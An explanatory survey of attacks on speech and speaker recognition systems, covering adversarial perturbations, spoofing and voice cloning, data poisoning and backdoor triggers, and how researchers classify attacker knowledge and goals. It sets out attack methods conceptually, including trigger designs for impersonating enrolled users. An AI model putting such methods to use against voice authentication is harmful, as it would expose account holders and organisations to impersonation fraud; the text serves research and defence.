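# A taxonomy of attacks and defences for speech and speaker recognition systems

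## How speech and speaker recognition work, and why attacks on them are classified

Speech recognition turns recorded speech into text, while speaker recognition decides whose voice is in a recording. Voice assistants, captioning services and dictation programs depend on speech recognition. Banks and phone makers use speaker recognition in place of a password or alongside one. Both technologies rely mostly on neural networks, and an attacker can make these networks err by altering the input without a person noticing anything wrong. For example, a smart speaker might transcribe an altered piece of music as an order to unlock the door, or a bank's system might accept a stranger's altered recording as the customer's voice.

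Researchers have published many such attacks since the mid-2010s, with very different assumptions about the attacker. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) tabulated eighteen of them in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"). One attack requires complete knowledge of the target model and about 1,000 queries, which are inputs the attacker submits to see the output. It can make the system transcribe a sentence of the attacker's choosing, provided the audio is delivered as a file. Another requires no knowledge of the model and 15 queries, takes seconds and works over a telephone line, but it can only make the transcript wrong. Comparing the two attacks' success rates is of little use without knowing these assumptions, which a taxonomy records.

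### From the microphone to the features

When someone says "lock the front door" to a voice assistant, the sound first travels through the air, which weakens it and mixes it with echoes and noise. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) treats this as the first stage of the speech recognition pipeline. The microphone then converts the sound into a voltage, an amplifier strengthens it, and a converter measures it thousands of times a second (often 16,000 for speech models). During preprocessing, a voice-activity detector picks out the stretches that contain speech, and a low-pass filter removes high frequencies.

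Tens of thousands of raw samples are an awkward input, so the system reduces them to features. The classic recipe yields mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). The system cuts the audio into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds, and a Fourier transform finds how much energy each frame holds at each frequency. A mel filter then regroups the frequencies on a scale that imitates human hearing:

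m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

Here f is a frequency in hertz and m is the same frequency in mels. The step from 1,000 to 2,000 Hz covers about 521 mels and the step from 7,000 to 8,000 Hz only about 138, so the features keep finer detail at low frequencies than at high ones. The system takes the logarithm of the energies because perceived loudness does not rise in proportion to intensity. Finally, it applies a cosine transform to each frame and keeps only a few of the resulting numbers.

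Engineers fixed all of these steps in advance, without using training data. Because the steps also lose information, many different waveforms produce the same or nearly the same features. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can therefore look for a waveform that preserves the features of a command but sounds meaningless to a person in the room.

### From the features to words

The neural network reads the frames in order and gives a probability for every character at each frame. Aligning characters with frames is difficult because a letter may stretch over several frames, people speak at different speeds, and the training transcripts do not mark where each letter begins. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), introduced in Graves et al. (2006), *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, addresses this by adding a blank symbol to the alphabet, written here as a hyphen. The network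 emits one symbol per frame. The decoder merges runs of the same symbol and then deletes the blanks, so "ll-oo-c-kk" becomes "lock".

The blank also keeps true double letters apart, so "lo-ok" gives "look", while "loook" gives "lok". Abdullah and colleagues illustrate decoding with the strings "llo-ockk" and "ll-ok-kk" for the spoken word "lock", but the rule in Hannun's *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (2017) collapses those strings to "loock" and "lokk". A dictionary or a language model (a model of which word sequences are likely) would have to correct them.

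Many frame-by-frame strings collapse to the same word, and CTC adds up their probabilities:

p(Y | X) = Σ_A Π_t p_t(a_t | X)

Here X is the audio, Y is a transcript, A is any alignment (a string of one symbol per frame) that collapses to Y, and a_t is the symbol in A at frame t. With five frames, "lock" has nine alignments, because either one of the four letters doubles or a single blank goes into one of five places. With 100 frames and 50 letters, the number approaches 10⁴⁰. Dynamic programming makes the sum over alignments feasible by merging those that have reached the same point.

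The sum matters because the most likely single alignment can give the wrong word. For example, suppose the first, second and fifth of five frames are certainly "l", "o" and "k". The third is a blank with probability 0.5, "o" with 0.3 and "c" with 0.2, and the fourth is "o" with 0.55 and "c" with 0.45. Picking the top symbol in each frame gives "lo-ok", which collapses to "look" and has probability 0.275. But "loock", "lo-ck" and "locck" all collapse to "lock", and their probabilities add up to 0.45. Decoders therefore use beam search, which adds the probabilities of alignments that agree so far and keeps only a limited number of partial transcripts, so it may miss the best one.

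Researchers score the result by word error rate (WER). Li's *Automatic Speech Recognition* defines this as the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a system transcribes "lock the front door" as "look at the front door", it makes one substitution and one insertion against four words, so the WER is 50%. Transcribing it as "unlock the front door" gives a WER of only 25%, even though it reverses the command. Insertions can push the WER above 100%.

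The WER under attack also has to be compared with the WER on similar audio without an attack. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists rates for English speech from around 2023–4 that range from 1.4% on clean audiobooks to 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. A WER of 25% after an attack would therefore show a large effect on clean audiobooks but none on the dinner-party recordings, where it is about the normal rate.

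### What has changed since the 2020 pipeline

Whisper, a family of speech models from the company OpenAI, shows how far current systems have moved. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet; according to *DiCoW* (2025), later versions used up to 5 million hours. Whisper drops the cosine transform and works from the logarithm of the mel energies, in 80 frequency bands at first and 128 in later versions. It takes 30 seconds at a time, as 3,000 overlapping frames. An encoder, built as a Transformer (a network in which each position in a sequence can draw on the others), turns these into internal representations, and a decoder writes the transcript one token, or piece of a word, at a time:

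p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = Π_i p(y_i | y₁, …, y_{i−1}, X)

Each token Whisper produces depends on both the audio and the text so far. In CTC, the symbol at one frame has no influence on the symbol at the next once the audio is given, so CTC systems usually gain from a separate language model. Whisper's decoder is itself a language model of sorts, and it can fill in text that the audio does not support. Radford and colleagues found that early versions produced plausible but almost always wrong speaker names, because so many internet transcripts include speakers' names. A short round of further training stopped this. The same network also detects speech and adds punctuation, which older pipelines did with separate components.

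CTC is still in use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems as of March 2026. Among the open models, 32 used Transformer decoders, 26 used CTC, 12 used large language models as decoders and 8 used transducers, another frame-by-frame method (a few hybrids count twice). A model with a Transformer decoder had the best average WER, 5.42%. The best CTC model came 34th with 7.40%, marginally ahead of Whisper Large v3 at 7.44%, and ran many times faster than either. Some newer designs also include CTC. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a system whose CTC decoder supplies a first guess to a large language model, which writes the final text. Attacks built around CTC therefore still have plenty of current targets, though these include few of the most accurate systems.

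### Where speaker recognition departs

A speaker recognition system has a similar front end but produces no transcript. Its network converts a whole utterance of any length into one fixed-length vector, which *A Review of Deep Learning Techniques for Speech Processing* (2023) calls a speaker embedding. Training places vectors from the same person close together and those from different people further apart.

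Heigold, Moreno and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Text-Dependent Speaker Verification*, describe the standard procedure. A new user enrols by speaking a few utterances, and the system averages their embeddings into a speaker model m. When a later utterance X arrives, the system computes its embedding e(X) and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

S = e(X) · m / (‖e(X)‖ ‖m‖)

If S exceeds a preset threshold, the system accepts the speaker. Otherwise it rejects.

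Speaker verification checks whether a voice belongs to the person it is supposed to belong to. Speaker identification determines which of several enrolled people is talking. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, divide identification into closed-set and open-set systems. A closed-set system always names someone on its list, even when a stranger speaks, while an open-set system can report that the voice matches no one enrolled. Abdullah and colleagues treat identification and verification together and describe the output as a probability for each speaker. This description suits a closed set but omits the threshold that an impostor must pass to fool a bank's system.

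Raising the threshold causes more false rejections of genuine users, and lowering it causes more false acceptances of impostors. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false rejection and false acceptance rates are equal. Suppose five genuine attempts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and five impostor attempts score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A threshold of 0.45 wrongly rejects one genuine attempt in five and wrongly accepts one impostor attempt in five, so the EER is 20%. A bank would probably prefer a threshold of 0.55, which stops every impostor in this set and still rejects only one customer.

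Current systems do far better than 20%, but the figure depends on the test conditions. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *ReDimNet2+*, cite a published EER of 0.29% for one model on full utterances from the VoxCeleb1 benchmark. When they ran the publicly released model of the same family on four-second clips, they measured 1.60%, and their own retrained version reached 0.35%. The impostors in such a benchmark are other people talking normally, so a low EER shows that the system can tell ordinary voices apart but is no evidence that it can resist audio prepared to fool it.

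### What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model errs where a human listener would not. The change itself is the perturbation. Abdullah and colleagues take the general objective from earlier work on images:

minimise over δ: ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + c · ‖δ‖

The original audio x is a list of samples, and the perturbation δ is a list of the same length. The attacker submits x + δ to the model f and wants the output f(x + δ) to be y. The loss ℓ falls as the output approaches y. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation, and the positive constant c sets how heavily that size counts. A larger c favours a quieter perturbation, which is less likely to work.

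The obvious loss for attacking a CTC system is −log p(y | x + δ). Training minimises the same quantity by adjusting the network, while the attacker leaves the network fixed and adjusts the audio. For attacks on speaker verification, the loss can be any quantity that falls as the cosine score with the victim's speaker model rises. An attacker who will accept any wrong output sets y to the correct output and reverses the sign of the loss.

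Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, replace the penalty with a hard limit, ‖δ‖ < ε, and minimise the loss alone. An attacker using the limit reports a success rate at a given ε, while one using the penalty reports how small the perturbation turned out to be. The choice of norm also matters, because the Euclidean norm limits the total energy of the change and the maximum norm limits the largest change to any one sample. Neither norm measures what a person hears.

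### Why results from images do not carry over directly

The objective came from image recognition, but Abdullah and colleagues argue that the findings from that field do not carry over to speech. Their first reason is fixed feature extraction. An image classifier usually works directly on pixels, whereas a speech system with hand-written features can also be attacked at the feature extraction step. There, the attacker exploits differences between those features and human hearing, and may need to know little about the network that follows. The argument still applies to Whisper, which computes mel energies by formula. It is weaker for models such as HuBERT, which, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, learns its own features from the raw waveform.

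Speech is also a sequence, and recurrent networks process it by carrying a memory from one time step to the next. Abdullah and colleagues point out that an attacker must follow the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the input lowers the loss) back through all of those steps, where it tends to vanish or explode. Transformers don't pass a memory through the audio step by step, so this difficulty has probably eased since 2020. The attacker must still make the system output a whole chosen sentence, while an attack on an image classifier needs only one wrong label.

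Decoding also makes attacks harder, because beam search makes discrete choices and an attacker cannot take a gradient through them. The attacker can instead use the CTC loss, which Hannun notes is differentiable with respect to the per-frame probabilities. But lowering this loss does not guarantee that the decoder will output the desired words, so the attacker has to run the decoder to check. Speaker recognition has no decoder, and in that respect it resembles image classification more closely than speech recognition does.

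Chen and colleagues are more hopeful about the same comparison between image and speech recognition. They regard both as perceptual systems, with enough in common that the larger image literature can suggest attacks and defences for speech. They also dispute Abdullah and colleagues' finding that audio attacks almost never work on models other than the one they were made for.

### Four ways of classifying the attacks

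Three groups of researchers classify the literature differently. Abdullah and colleagues classify it by threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Chen and colleagues classify it by the module that an attack exploits, from the transmission channel and the microphone to the language-processing component that acts on the finished text. Lan and colleagues cover only speaker recognition. They separate attacks that optimise a perturbation from attacks that use signal processing, and proactive defences from passive ones.

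Kamel and colleagues' revised survey of voice authentication covers literature up to March 2026 and widens the field to include poisoned training data and synthetic voices. They compare attacks mainly by what the attacker knows, how the audio arrives and how broadly the attack generalises. They also identify some new systems that the older schemes fit badly. These systems give recordings to a large language model and ask it in words whether the speaker is the same person, and an attacker might influence the answer by hiding spoken instructions in the audio.

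## What the attacker wants, and what counts as an attack

Abdullah and colleagues call an attack targeted if the attacker needs a chosen output, and untargeted if any incorrect output will do. Playing altered music to a voice-controlled lock is a targeted attack, because one particular command must appear in the transcript. A caller who wants to keep a phone-surveillance system from searching their conversations needs only an untargeted attack.

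In their running example, a recording says "lock". An untargeted attack succeeds if the system writes anything else, while a targeted attack might succeed only if it writes "open". The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target, and they suggest that "clock" may be easier to reach from "lock" than "open" is. In speaker identification, an untargeted attack makes the system name anyone but the real speaker, and a targeted attack makes it name a chosen person, such as Bob. In speaker verification, a targeted attack makes the system accept a stranger as Bob. Surveys disagree about whether an attack on verification can be untargeted at all.

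### How much audio goes in and how much text changes

Attacks on transcription also differ in how much of the transcript they change. Abdullah and colleagues call this output granularity. Their term input granularity refers to how much of the audio the attacker has to alter. Either can be a phoneme (a distinct unit of sound, such as the "l" in "lock"), a word or a sentence. For example, an attack that garbles a whole sentence by altering one phoneme has phoneme-level input granularity and sentence-level output granularity. If the attacker has to alter the whole sentence to change one word, the input granularity is sentence-level and the output granularity is word-level.

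Such mismatches are rare in practice. Of the eighteen attacks in their table, fifteen work on sentences at both ends and two on single words at both ends. The remaining one, the telephone attack that needs only 15 queries, covers all three levels and is the only untargeted attack in the table.

Output granularity matters a great deal for untargeted attacks, because long sentences often contain errors even without an attacker. If a system gets each word wrong with a probability of 5%, independently of the other words, it will make at least one mistake in 64% of twenty-word sentences. An untargeted attack therefore starts from a 64% success rate if every imperfect sentence counts as a success, while a targeted attack that needs twenty chosen words starts from practically zero.

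The scheme doesn't fit speaker recognition well, because a speaker recognition system gives one answer per recording, whatever its length. Even so, the table lists sentence-level output for an attack by Kreuk and colleagues that works only on speaker recognition.

### Impersonation and concealment

Lan and colleagues regard every adversarial attack on speaker verification as targeted, because the system can only answer yes or no. Only one of those answers is wrong in any given case, so an attacker who wants any wrong answer wants the same result as one who wants a specific wrong answer. But this argument would equally support calling every such attack untargeted. Kamel and colleagues instead count an attack as targeted if it makes the system accept the attacker as a specific user, and they list denial of access among the untargeted goals.

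An attacker may attempt impersonation, which makes the system report a match between two different speakers, or concealment, which makes it miss a real match. A stranger who imitates a bank's customer is attempting impersonation. A man whom the bank has banned for fraud, and whose voice it keeps on file, is attempting concealment if he calls under a new name and alters his voice so that it doesn't match the file. Lan and colleagues' rule classes both as targeted attacks. Separating them is more informative, because the banned man is not imitating anyone and almost any voice except his own would work.

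The two goals probably also differ in difficulty. With a cosine threshold, a voice passes only if its embedding falls inside a cone around the enrolled speaker model. Embeddings usually have a hundred or more dimensions, and in such a space two random directions are almost at right angles, so nearly all directions lie outside the cone. An impersonator has to move the embedding into the cone, while someone hiding their identity can move it out in any direction. Kamel and colleagues make much the same point about targeted and untargeted attacks in general.

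Published results can show whether an attack achieved impersonation or concealment if they report the right error rate. Lan and colleagues list the false-positive rate, which rises when impersonation works, and the false-negative rate, which rises when concealment works. The equal error rate does not distinguish between the two goals. For example, Kamel and colleagues report that the attack by Kreuk and colleagues cut a system's accuracy from 85.5% to 37.5%, which on its own is consistent with either goal. But the false-positive rate rose from 4.88% to 94.63%, so the attack made the system accept impostors.

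Concealment can be a targeted attack as well as an untargeted one. Abdullah and colleagues' examples of targeted attacks on speaker recognition include making the system treat a recording as silence, in which case the attacker hides by choosing the output. In closed-set identification, the system must name someone, so hiding also makes it attribute the recording to somebody else.

### Spoofing, and attacks on the spoofing detector

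In all of these examples, an attacker alters audio or someone disguises their voice when the system is already in use. Researchers also use "attack" for corrupting a system's training data, for spoofing, and for deceiving spoofing detectors.

Spoofing means presenting replayed, synthetic or converted speech as a real person's live voice. *MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines the variants. In a replay attack, the attacker records the victim and plays the recording to the system. The paper describes a synthesis attack as joining clips of the victim into complete sentences, though current text-to-speech systems can generate entirely new sentences in a cloned voice. Voice conversion keeps the words of a recording but makes them sound as if someone else spoke them.

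An adversarial example fools only the model, whereas a good voice clone also fools human listeners. In a replay attack, the verification model correctly matches the voice to the speaker. The attack succeeds because nothing checks whether the speaker is present.

Reviews differ on whether human mimicry is spoofing or an adversarial attack. Lan and colleagues cite an earlier review that counts it as spoofing. Kamel and colleagues discuss it under adversarial attacks, and report that professional impersonators raised a system's false acceptance rate only from 9.03% to 11.61%. Spoofing seems the better label because the impersonators altered no recording, although their speech was live and neither synthetic nor converted. Kamel and colleagues also classify as adversarial an attack by Ahmed and colleagues in which people speak through plastic pipes. An algorithm chooses the pipes' dimensions so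 that their resonance shifts the voice towards the victim's. The attack succeeded 60% of the time, and it leaves no traces of synthesis for a detector to find.

Spoofing has little meaning for a system that only transcribes. If the system takes dictation from anyone, transcribing a synthetic voice correctly is not an error. Abdullah and colleagues left replay out of their taxonomy because, they argued, it exploits no specific part of the processing pipeline. That is reasonable for transcription, but it leaves out the oldest threat to speaker verification. Kamel and colleagues date the first documented attack on voice authentication, a replay, to the 1990s.

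Many verification systems now have a separate detector for spoofed speech, and an attacker may have to get past both. Kamel and colleagues call this adversarial spoofing. The attacker typically starts from a synthetic or converted voice and adds a perturbation that minimises a combined loss:

L_auth + λ · L_spoof

L_auth falls as the verification system comes closer to accepting the voice, and L_spoof falls as the detector comes closer to classifying it as genuine. A change that lowers one may raise the other, so the attacker uses the weight λ to set the balance.

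### Poisoning and backdoors

A poisoning attacker alters part of the training data so that any model trained on it misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. Developers often crowdsource speech or take it from public repositories, and they cannot check every recording by hand. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues knew of no poisoning attacks on speech. Two papers presented such attacks in October of that year, one on speech recognition and one on speaker verification.

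In *VenoMave*, Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) attacked a system that recognises spoken digits. They made newly trained systems transcribe one chosen recording of "eight" as "nine", without altering the recording. The network's last layer is a linear classifier, so if it assigns several points to one class, it also assigns everything between them to that class. The researchers therefore modified training audio for "nine" until its internal representation surrounded that of the chosen "eight". They did not know the victim's network, so they prepared the audio on surrogate models they had trained themselves.

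The attack succeeded in 86.67% of cases and modified an average of only about 25 seconds of audio, or 0.17% of the training set. All the labels stayed correct, and listeners transcribed more than 85% of the modified samples as labelled, so a person checking the data would probably notice little. However, the poison works only for the recording the attacker chose in advance.

A backdoor removes this restriction. Suppose an attacker wants to pass any voice off as that of an employee called Anna. The attacker takes a small share of the training recordings, by many different speakers, adds the same trigger to each, such as a click or a faint tone, and relabels them all as Anna. When the developer trains the model as usual, the network learns to associate the trigger with Anna because it is the one thing these recordings have in common. The network still learns the other speakers from the untouched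 recordings, so ordinary tests look normal. Later, the attacker adds the trigger to a new recording, and the system identifies the speaker as Anna.

*Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes backdoors with three numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data the attacker altered. Benign accuracy is the infected model's accuracy on normal inputs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target.

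In *GDBack*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report all three for speaker identification. Their trigger is a filter that delays some frequencies slightly more than others but barely changes the strength of any. They tested three kinds of network on two datasets, each with 251 speakers. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the success rate averaged 97.00% and ranged from 94.66% to 99.70%. Benign accuracy was at most 0.85 percentage points lower than that of clean models, and in some cases it was higher.

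They also found that one of the infected models had learned to respond to this particular filter, not to unusual audio in general. It named the target speaker for 0.20% of clean recordings. The rate was 99.80% when the researchers kept only the filter's effect on timing (the phase), and 0.30% when they kept only its effect on strength. Undoing the filter brought the rate down to 0.10%. Moving the filter's centre by 500 Hz in either direction cut the success rate from 98.70% to 1.50% or less.

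Speaker verification is a harder target because customers enrol after training, so the attacker has no label to attach the trigger to. In *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020) first tried giving every training speaker the same trigger. This failed almost completely in three of four tests. In the fourth it succeeded 99.5% of the time but raised the equal error rate from the clean model's 12.0% to 21.1%, which a developer would notice. They then sorted the training speakers into 20 groups with similar voices and gave each group its own trigger. The attacker plays all the triggers in turn and hopes the customer's voice resembles those in one of the groups. With 15% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded for 45% to 63.5% of enrolments.

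Guo and colleagues replaced the 20 triggers with a single three-second trigger. They designed it to lie close to as many training speakers as possible, because they expected a new customer to resemble at least one of them. The average cosine similarity between a newcomer and their closest match was about 0.5 when there were 100 public speakers and above 0.7 when there were 900. In tests on 310 speakers, the trigger succeeded every time at a poisoning rate of 15% and about half the time at 3%.

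This attack is hard to classify as targeted or untargeted. Each call is targeted, because the attacker claims a particular customer's name and needs the system to accept it. But the same sound works for every customer, and the attacker had none of them in mind when preparing it. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), the attacker does choose specific targets, using clicking sounds to target up to 50 speakers at once in identification, with success rates of up to 95.04%. For verification, the attacker uses the most similar training speaker as a stand-in for the customer, and the success rate reaches up to 90% when the two voices are very alike.

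An attacker can also interfere with enrolment. Suppose the victim's and the attacker's embeddings are vectors of length one at right angles, so the attacker would normally score 0 against the victim's speaker model. If half of the enrolment recordings are the attacker's, the speaker model becomes the average of the two vectors, and both people score 1/√2, or about 0.71. The victim can still log in, so has no reason to suspect anything. Kamel and colleagues describe an attack of this kind by Li and colleagues (2023), which also flipped labels in the training data and succeeded up to 90% of the time. They object that the attack assumed ten enrolment recordings, whereas real systems usually take one to three. With one false recording out of three, the attacker in this example would score only 0.45.

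### Four classes and three axes

Lan and colleagues kept to adversarial attacks, as Abdullah and colleagues had mostly done. Kamel and colleagues cover 86 studies in four classes: data poisoning, adversarial attacks, deepfakes and adversarial spoofing. To their three main axes of attacker knowledge, delivery and generality they add the goal, the stage at which the attack happens and the complexity of its preparation, so their comparison has six columns:

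| Class | Knowledge of the model | Goal | Stage | Delivery | Complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | White- or grey-box | Either | Training | Over-the-line | 1–2 | Customised |
| Adversarial | White-, grey- or black-box | Either | Use | Line or air | 2–4 | Universal or transferable |
| Deepfake | Black-box | Targeted | Use | Line or air | 1–3 | Transferable |
| Adversarial spoofing | White- or grey-box | Either | Use | Line or air | 3–4 | Customised |

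White-box, grey-box and black-box attackers know progressively less about the system. An over-the-line attack delivers the audio digitally, while an over-the-air attack plays it through a loudspeaker. A customised attack is made for one model, input or speaker, a universal attack works across many, and a transferable attack works on models other than the one used to prepare it. Complexity runs from level 0, where the attacker doesn't transform the audio, to level 4, where the attacker refines it using the system's responses. Kamel et al. call level 4 "adaptive", but Abdullah et al. and Lan et al. use that word for an attacker who knows the defence.

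Replay is at level 0, which no row of the table includes. Kamel and colleagues discuss replay at several points, but their deepfake class covers only synthetic and converted speech, so replay, the simplest form of spoofing, has no class of its own.

The poisoning row is too narrow for Guo and colleagues' attack, which assumes no knowledge of the model, works on any enrolled customer and also succeeded through a loudspeaker and over the telephone. This is partly because a backdoor involves two deliveries, and the table has only one column for delivery. The poisoned data reaches the developer as files, and the trigger reaches the finished system later, possibly by another route.

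The classes also overlap because they mix different criteria. Poisoning is defined by when the attack happens, deepfakes by how the attacker makes the audio, and adversarial spoofing by which components the attacker has to deceive. The SyntheticPop attack meets two of these criteria. It poisons the training data of a system that detects the small pops of breath a live speaker makes. Poisoning 20% of the data reduced accuracy from 69% to 14%. Kamel and colleagues list the attack under poisoning, though it undermines a check against spoofing. Their survey excludes papers on speech recognition alone, such as *VenoMave*.

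### A fraud that deceived a person

In February 2026 the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. It asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction, and was followed by a phone call, apparently from a senior partner at a law firm. The callers had used AI to clone the lawyer's voice, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). The chairman knew the lawyer personally and believed the voice was real, as Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) recounts. He had €95 million transferred to foreign accounts, and about €36 million of it was still missing in September.

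Neither account mentions a speaker recognition system, so on this evidence the fraud was an impersonation but not an attack on speaker recognition. The cloned voice deceived the chairman after he had read a plausible message, and emails that seemed to come from the law firm then supplied the account details. Il Post uses the word "spoofing", but to mean faking the identity of a caller or sender. A verification system would have compared only the voice with enrolled recordings, without considering the message or the emails. The chairman's deception is therefore weak evidence of whether the cloned voice would have passed such a check.

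The same caution applies to the three frauds that open Kamel and colleagues' survey. In 2019 a cloned voice persuaded an energy executive to transfer €220,000, in 2020 criminals used one to defraud a bank of about $35 million, and in 2024 a video call with fake colleagues cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. None of these cases, as the survey describes them, involved voice authentication, yet Kamel and colleagues conclude that weaknesses in voice authentication are already a route to large-scale fraud.

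## What the attacker knows and may ask the system

How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker knows about the system and how freely they can try things out on it. Abdullah and colleagues sort the knowledge into five categories. Task covers the problem the model solves and the data it learned from. The remaining categories are stages of the pipeline: preprocessing, feature extraction, inference (the network's architecture and weights) and decoding. An attacker belongs to one of four kinds, depending on which categories they know:

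| Attacker | Task | Preprocessing | Feature extraction | Inference | Decoding | Example of a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | An open-source model such as DeepSpeech 2 |
| Grey-box | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Microsoft's Azure speaker recognition |
| Black-box | Yes | No | No | No | No | Google's speech service, Alexa, Siri |
| No-box | No | No | No | No | No | A telephone surveillance system |

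In the Azure example, the task and the feature extraction are public and the rest is secret. The rest supposedly includes decoding, which speaker recognition systems don't have. Grey-box covers 29 of the 32 possible combinations of five categories that are each known or unknown, and the other three labels cover one each.

The scheme also treats each category as all or nothing, so an attacker who knows one component of a category counts as knowing the rest. Someone who knows a network's architecture would count as knowing its weights, which are usually much harder to get. Similarly, anyone who knows that Alexa transcribes English counts as knowing its training data, though they can infer almost nothing from that about which recordings it contains.

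The no-box example is also odd because the woman it describes may differ from a black-box attacker only in her access to the system. She knows only that someone will capture and transcribe her phone calls. That is knowledge of the task, and a black-box attacker may know no more about Siri. Unlike that attacker, though, she has no way to try audio on the system.

### How many queries, and what comes back

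An attacker can have unlimited query access to a model without seeing any of its parameters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), which classifies 164 attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware but inside an encrypted enclave.

With a remote service, many queries may alert the owner, and most commercial services charge for each one. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) notes that a five-second clip contains 80,000 audio samples, so estimating the gradient once by changing each sample in turn takes 80,000 queries. The paper's attack instead tested 100 random samples per round, but at that rate the maximum of 3,000 rounds would still take about 300,000 queries. If each query cost a tenth of a cent, that would be $300 for one recording,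 compared with 1.5 cents for 15 queries. A determined attacker could probably afford this but might not escape notice.

Query counts are hard to compare across papers. The 2020 table by Abdullah and colleagues gives a count for only five of its eighteen attacks. Two of the five have similar counts: a white-box attack with 1,000 queries and Devil's Whisper, a black-box attack on commercial assistants, with 1,500. The white-box attacker can run the queries on a private copy of the model, free and unobserved, while Devil's Whisper has to send its queries to a system that somebody else is watching.

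What an attacker can learn also depends on how much the system returns. Given a recording of "lock", a system might internally assign 90% to "lock", 7% to "look" and 3% to "lokk". Suppose a small perturbation shifts this to 60%, 37% and 3%. An attacker who receives the probabilities can see that the change is working, while one who receives only the label sees "lock" both times. Some services return something in between. Chen and colleagues, for example, checked the five best transcripts when they tested Microsoft's speech service.

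A service can withhold its scores, which makes an attack harder to design but does not rule it out. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) presents this as an easy defence against earlier black-box attacks, all of which it describes as relying heavily on scores. That description is too sweeping, since the 2020 table already had eight attacks that used only labels. The 2021 paper's own attack, Occam, needs only the final decision and succeeded every time against speech and speaker recognition services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Alibaba.

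Access to confidence scores does not automatically make an attack stronger. Suya and colleagues built an attack on image classifiers that uses the confidence of the top answer. It clearly beat the previous best attack of that kind, but an existing attack that ignored the confidence mostly did better still. A label for the attacker's knowledge describes what information was available, but researchers may not yet have found a good use for that information.

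### The disagreement over "black-box"

Taori and colleagues' attack falls into different classes depending on whose definition one applies:

| Source | What "black-box" means | Class of Taori and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | The attacker sees only the network's outputs, which may include raw scores | Black-box |
| Abdullah and colleagues | The attacker knows only the task | Grey-box |
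| Chen and colleagues | The attacker knows nothing about the system's modules | Black-box |
| Lan and colleagues | The attacker gets only pairs of inputs and outputs | Black-box if scores count as outputs |
| Kamel and colleagues | The attack needs no access to gradients | Black-box |

Abdullah and colleagues call the attack grey-box because it uses probabilities. This is a weak reason under their own scheme, which lists the system's output under access, not knowledge. Elsewhere they classify the same attack as black-box.

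The access that Taori and colleagues had to the model is a better reason for calling their attack grey-box. They score each attempt by computing the CTC loss, so they have to know that the model uses CTC and must receive a probability for every character in every frame. By their description, the model has 28 symbols and 50 frames a second, which makes 7,000 numbers for a five-second clip. They also replaced the model's usual beam search with a simpler decoder that takes the most likely symbol in each frame, which nobody can do to a remote service. They acknowledge that a real attacker would usually get only text back, so their experiment is weak evidence about what such an attacker could do.

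The definitions also disagree about attackers who cannot query the system. Chen and colleagues' black-box class includes them, along with attackers who can. Lan and colleagues' definition excludes them because they get no outputs. A later paper, *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), uses "zero-query black-box" for attacks that send the target nothing while generating the audio. The label still allows queries afterwards. An attacker could prepare a hundred recordings offline, try them all on the target and keep the one that works, and the attack would still count as zero-query.

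### Who answers Kenansville's fifteen queries

The 2020 table labels the Kenansville attack, the untargeted attack that works over the telephone, "no-box" but lists 15 queries for it. This is puzzling because a no-box attacker has no system to query.

The original paper, *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019), describes an attack that removes the faintest components of a recording, which listeners hardly miss. Removing too little leaves the transcript correct and removing too much makes the audio unintelligible, so the attacker searches for the smallest removal that works, halving the range with each query and stopping after at most 15. Fifteen queries are enough to pick out one setting among 32,768. The attacker sends the queries to the target itself and uses only the label that comes back. By the 2020 definitions this is a black-box attack, because the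 attacker knows that Google's service transcribes English and can send it audio.

A dissident under surveillance can't run this search on the government's system. The paper suggests preparing the audio on a system that is hard to fool, such as Google's model for phone calls, and hoping that the government's system is easier to fool. The 15 queries then go to Google and none go to the target. So the table's entry combines the label of one attacker with the query count of another. The original paper has "Black/No" in its own comparison table, which at least suggests that there are two attackers.

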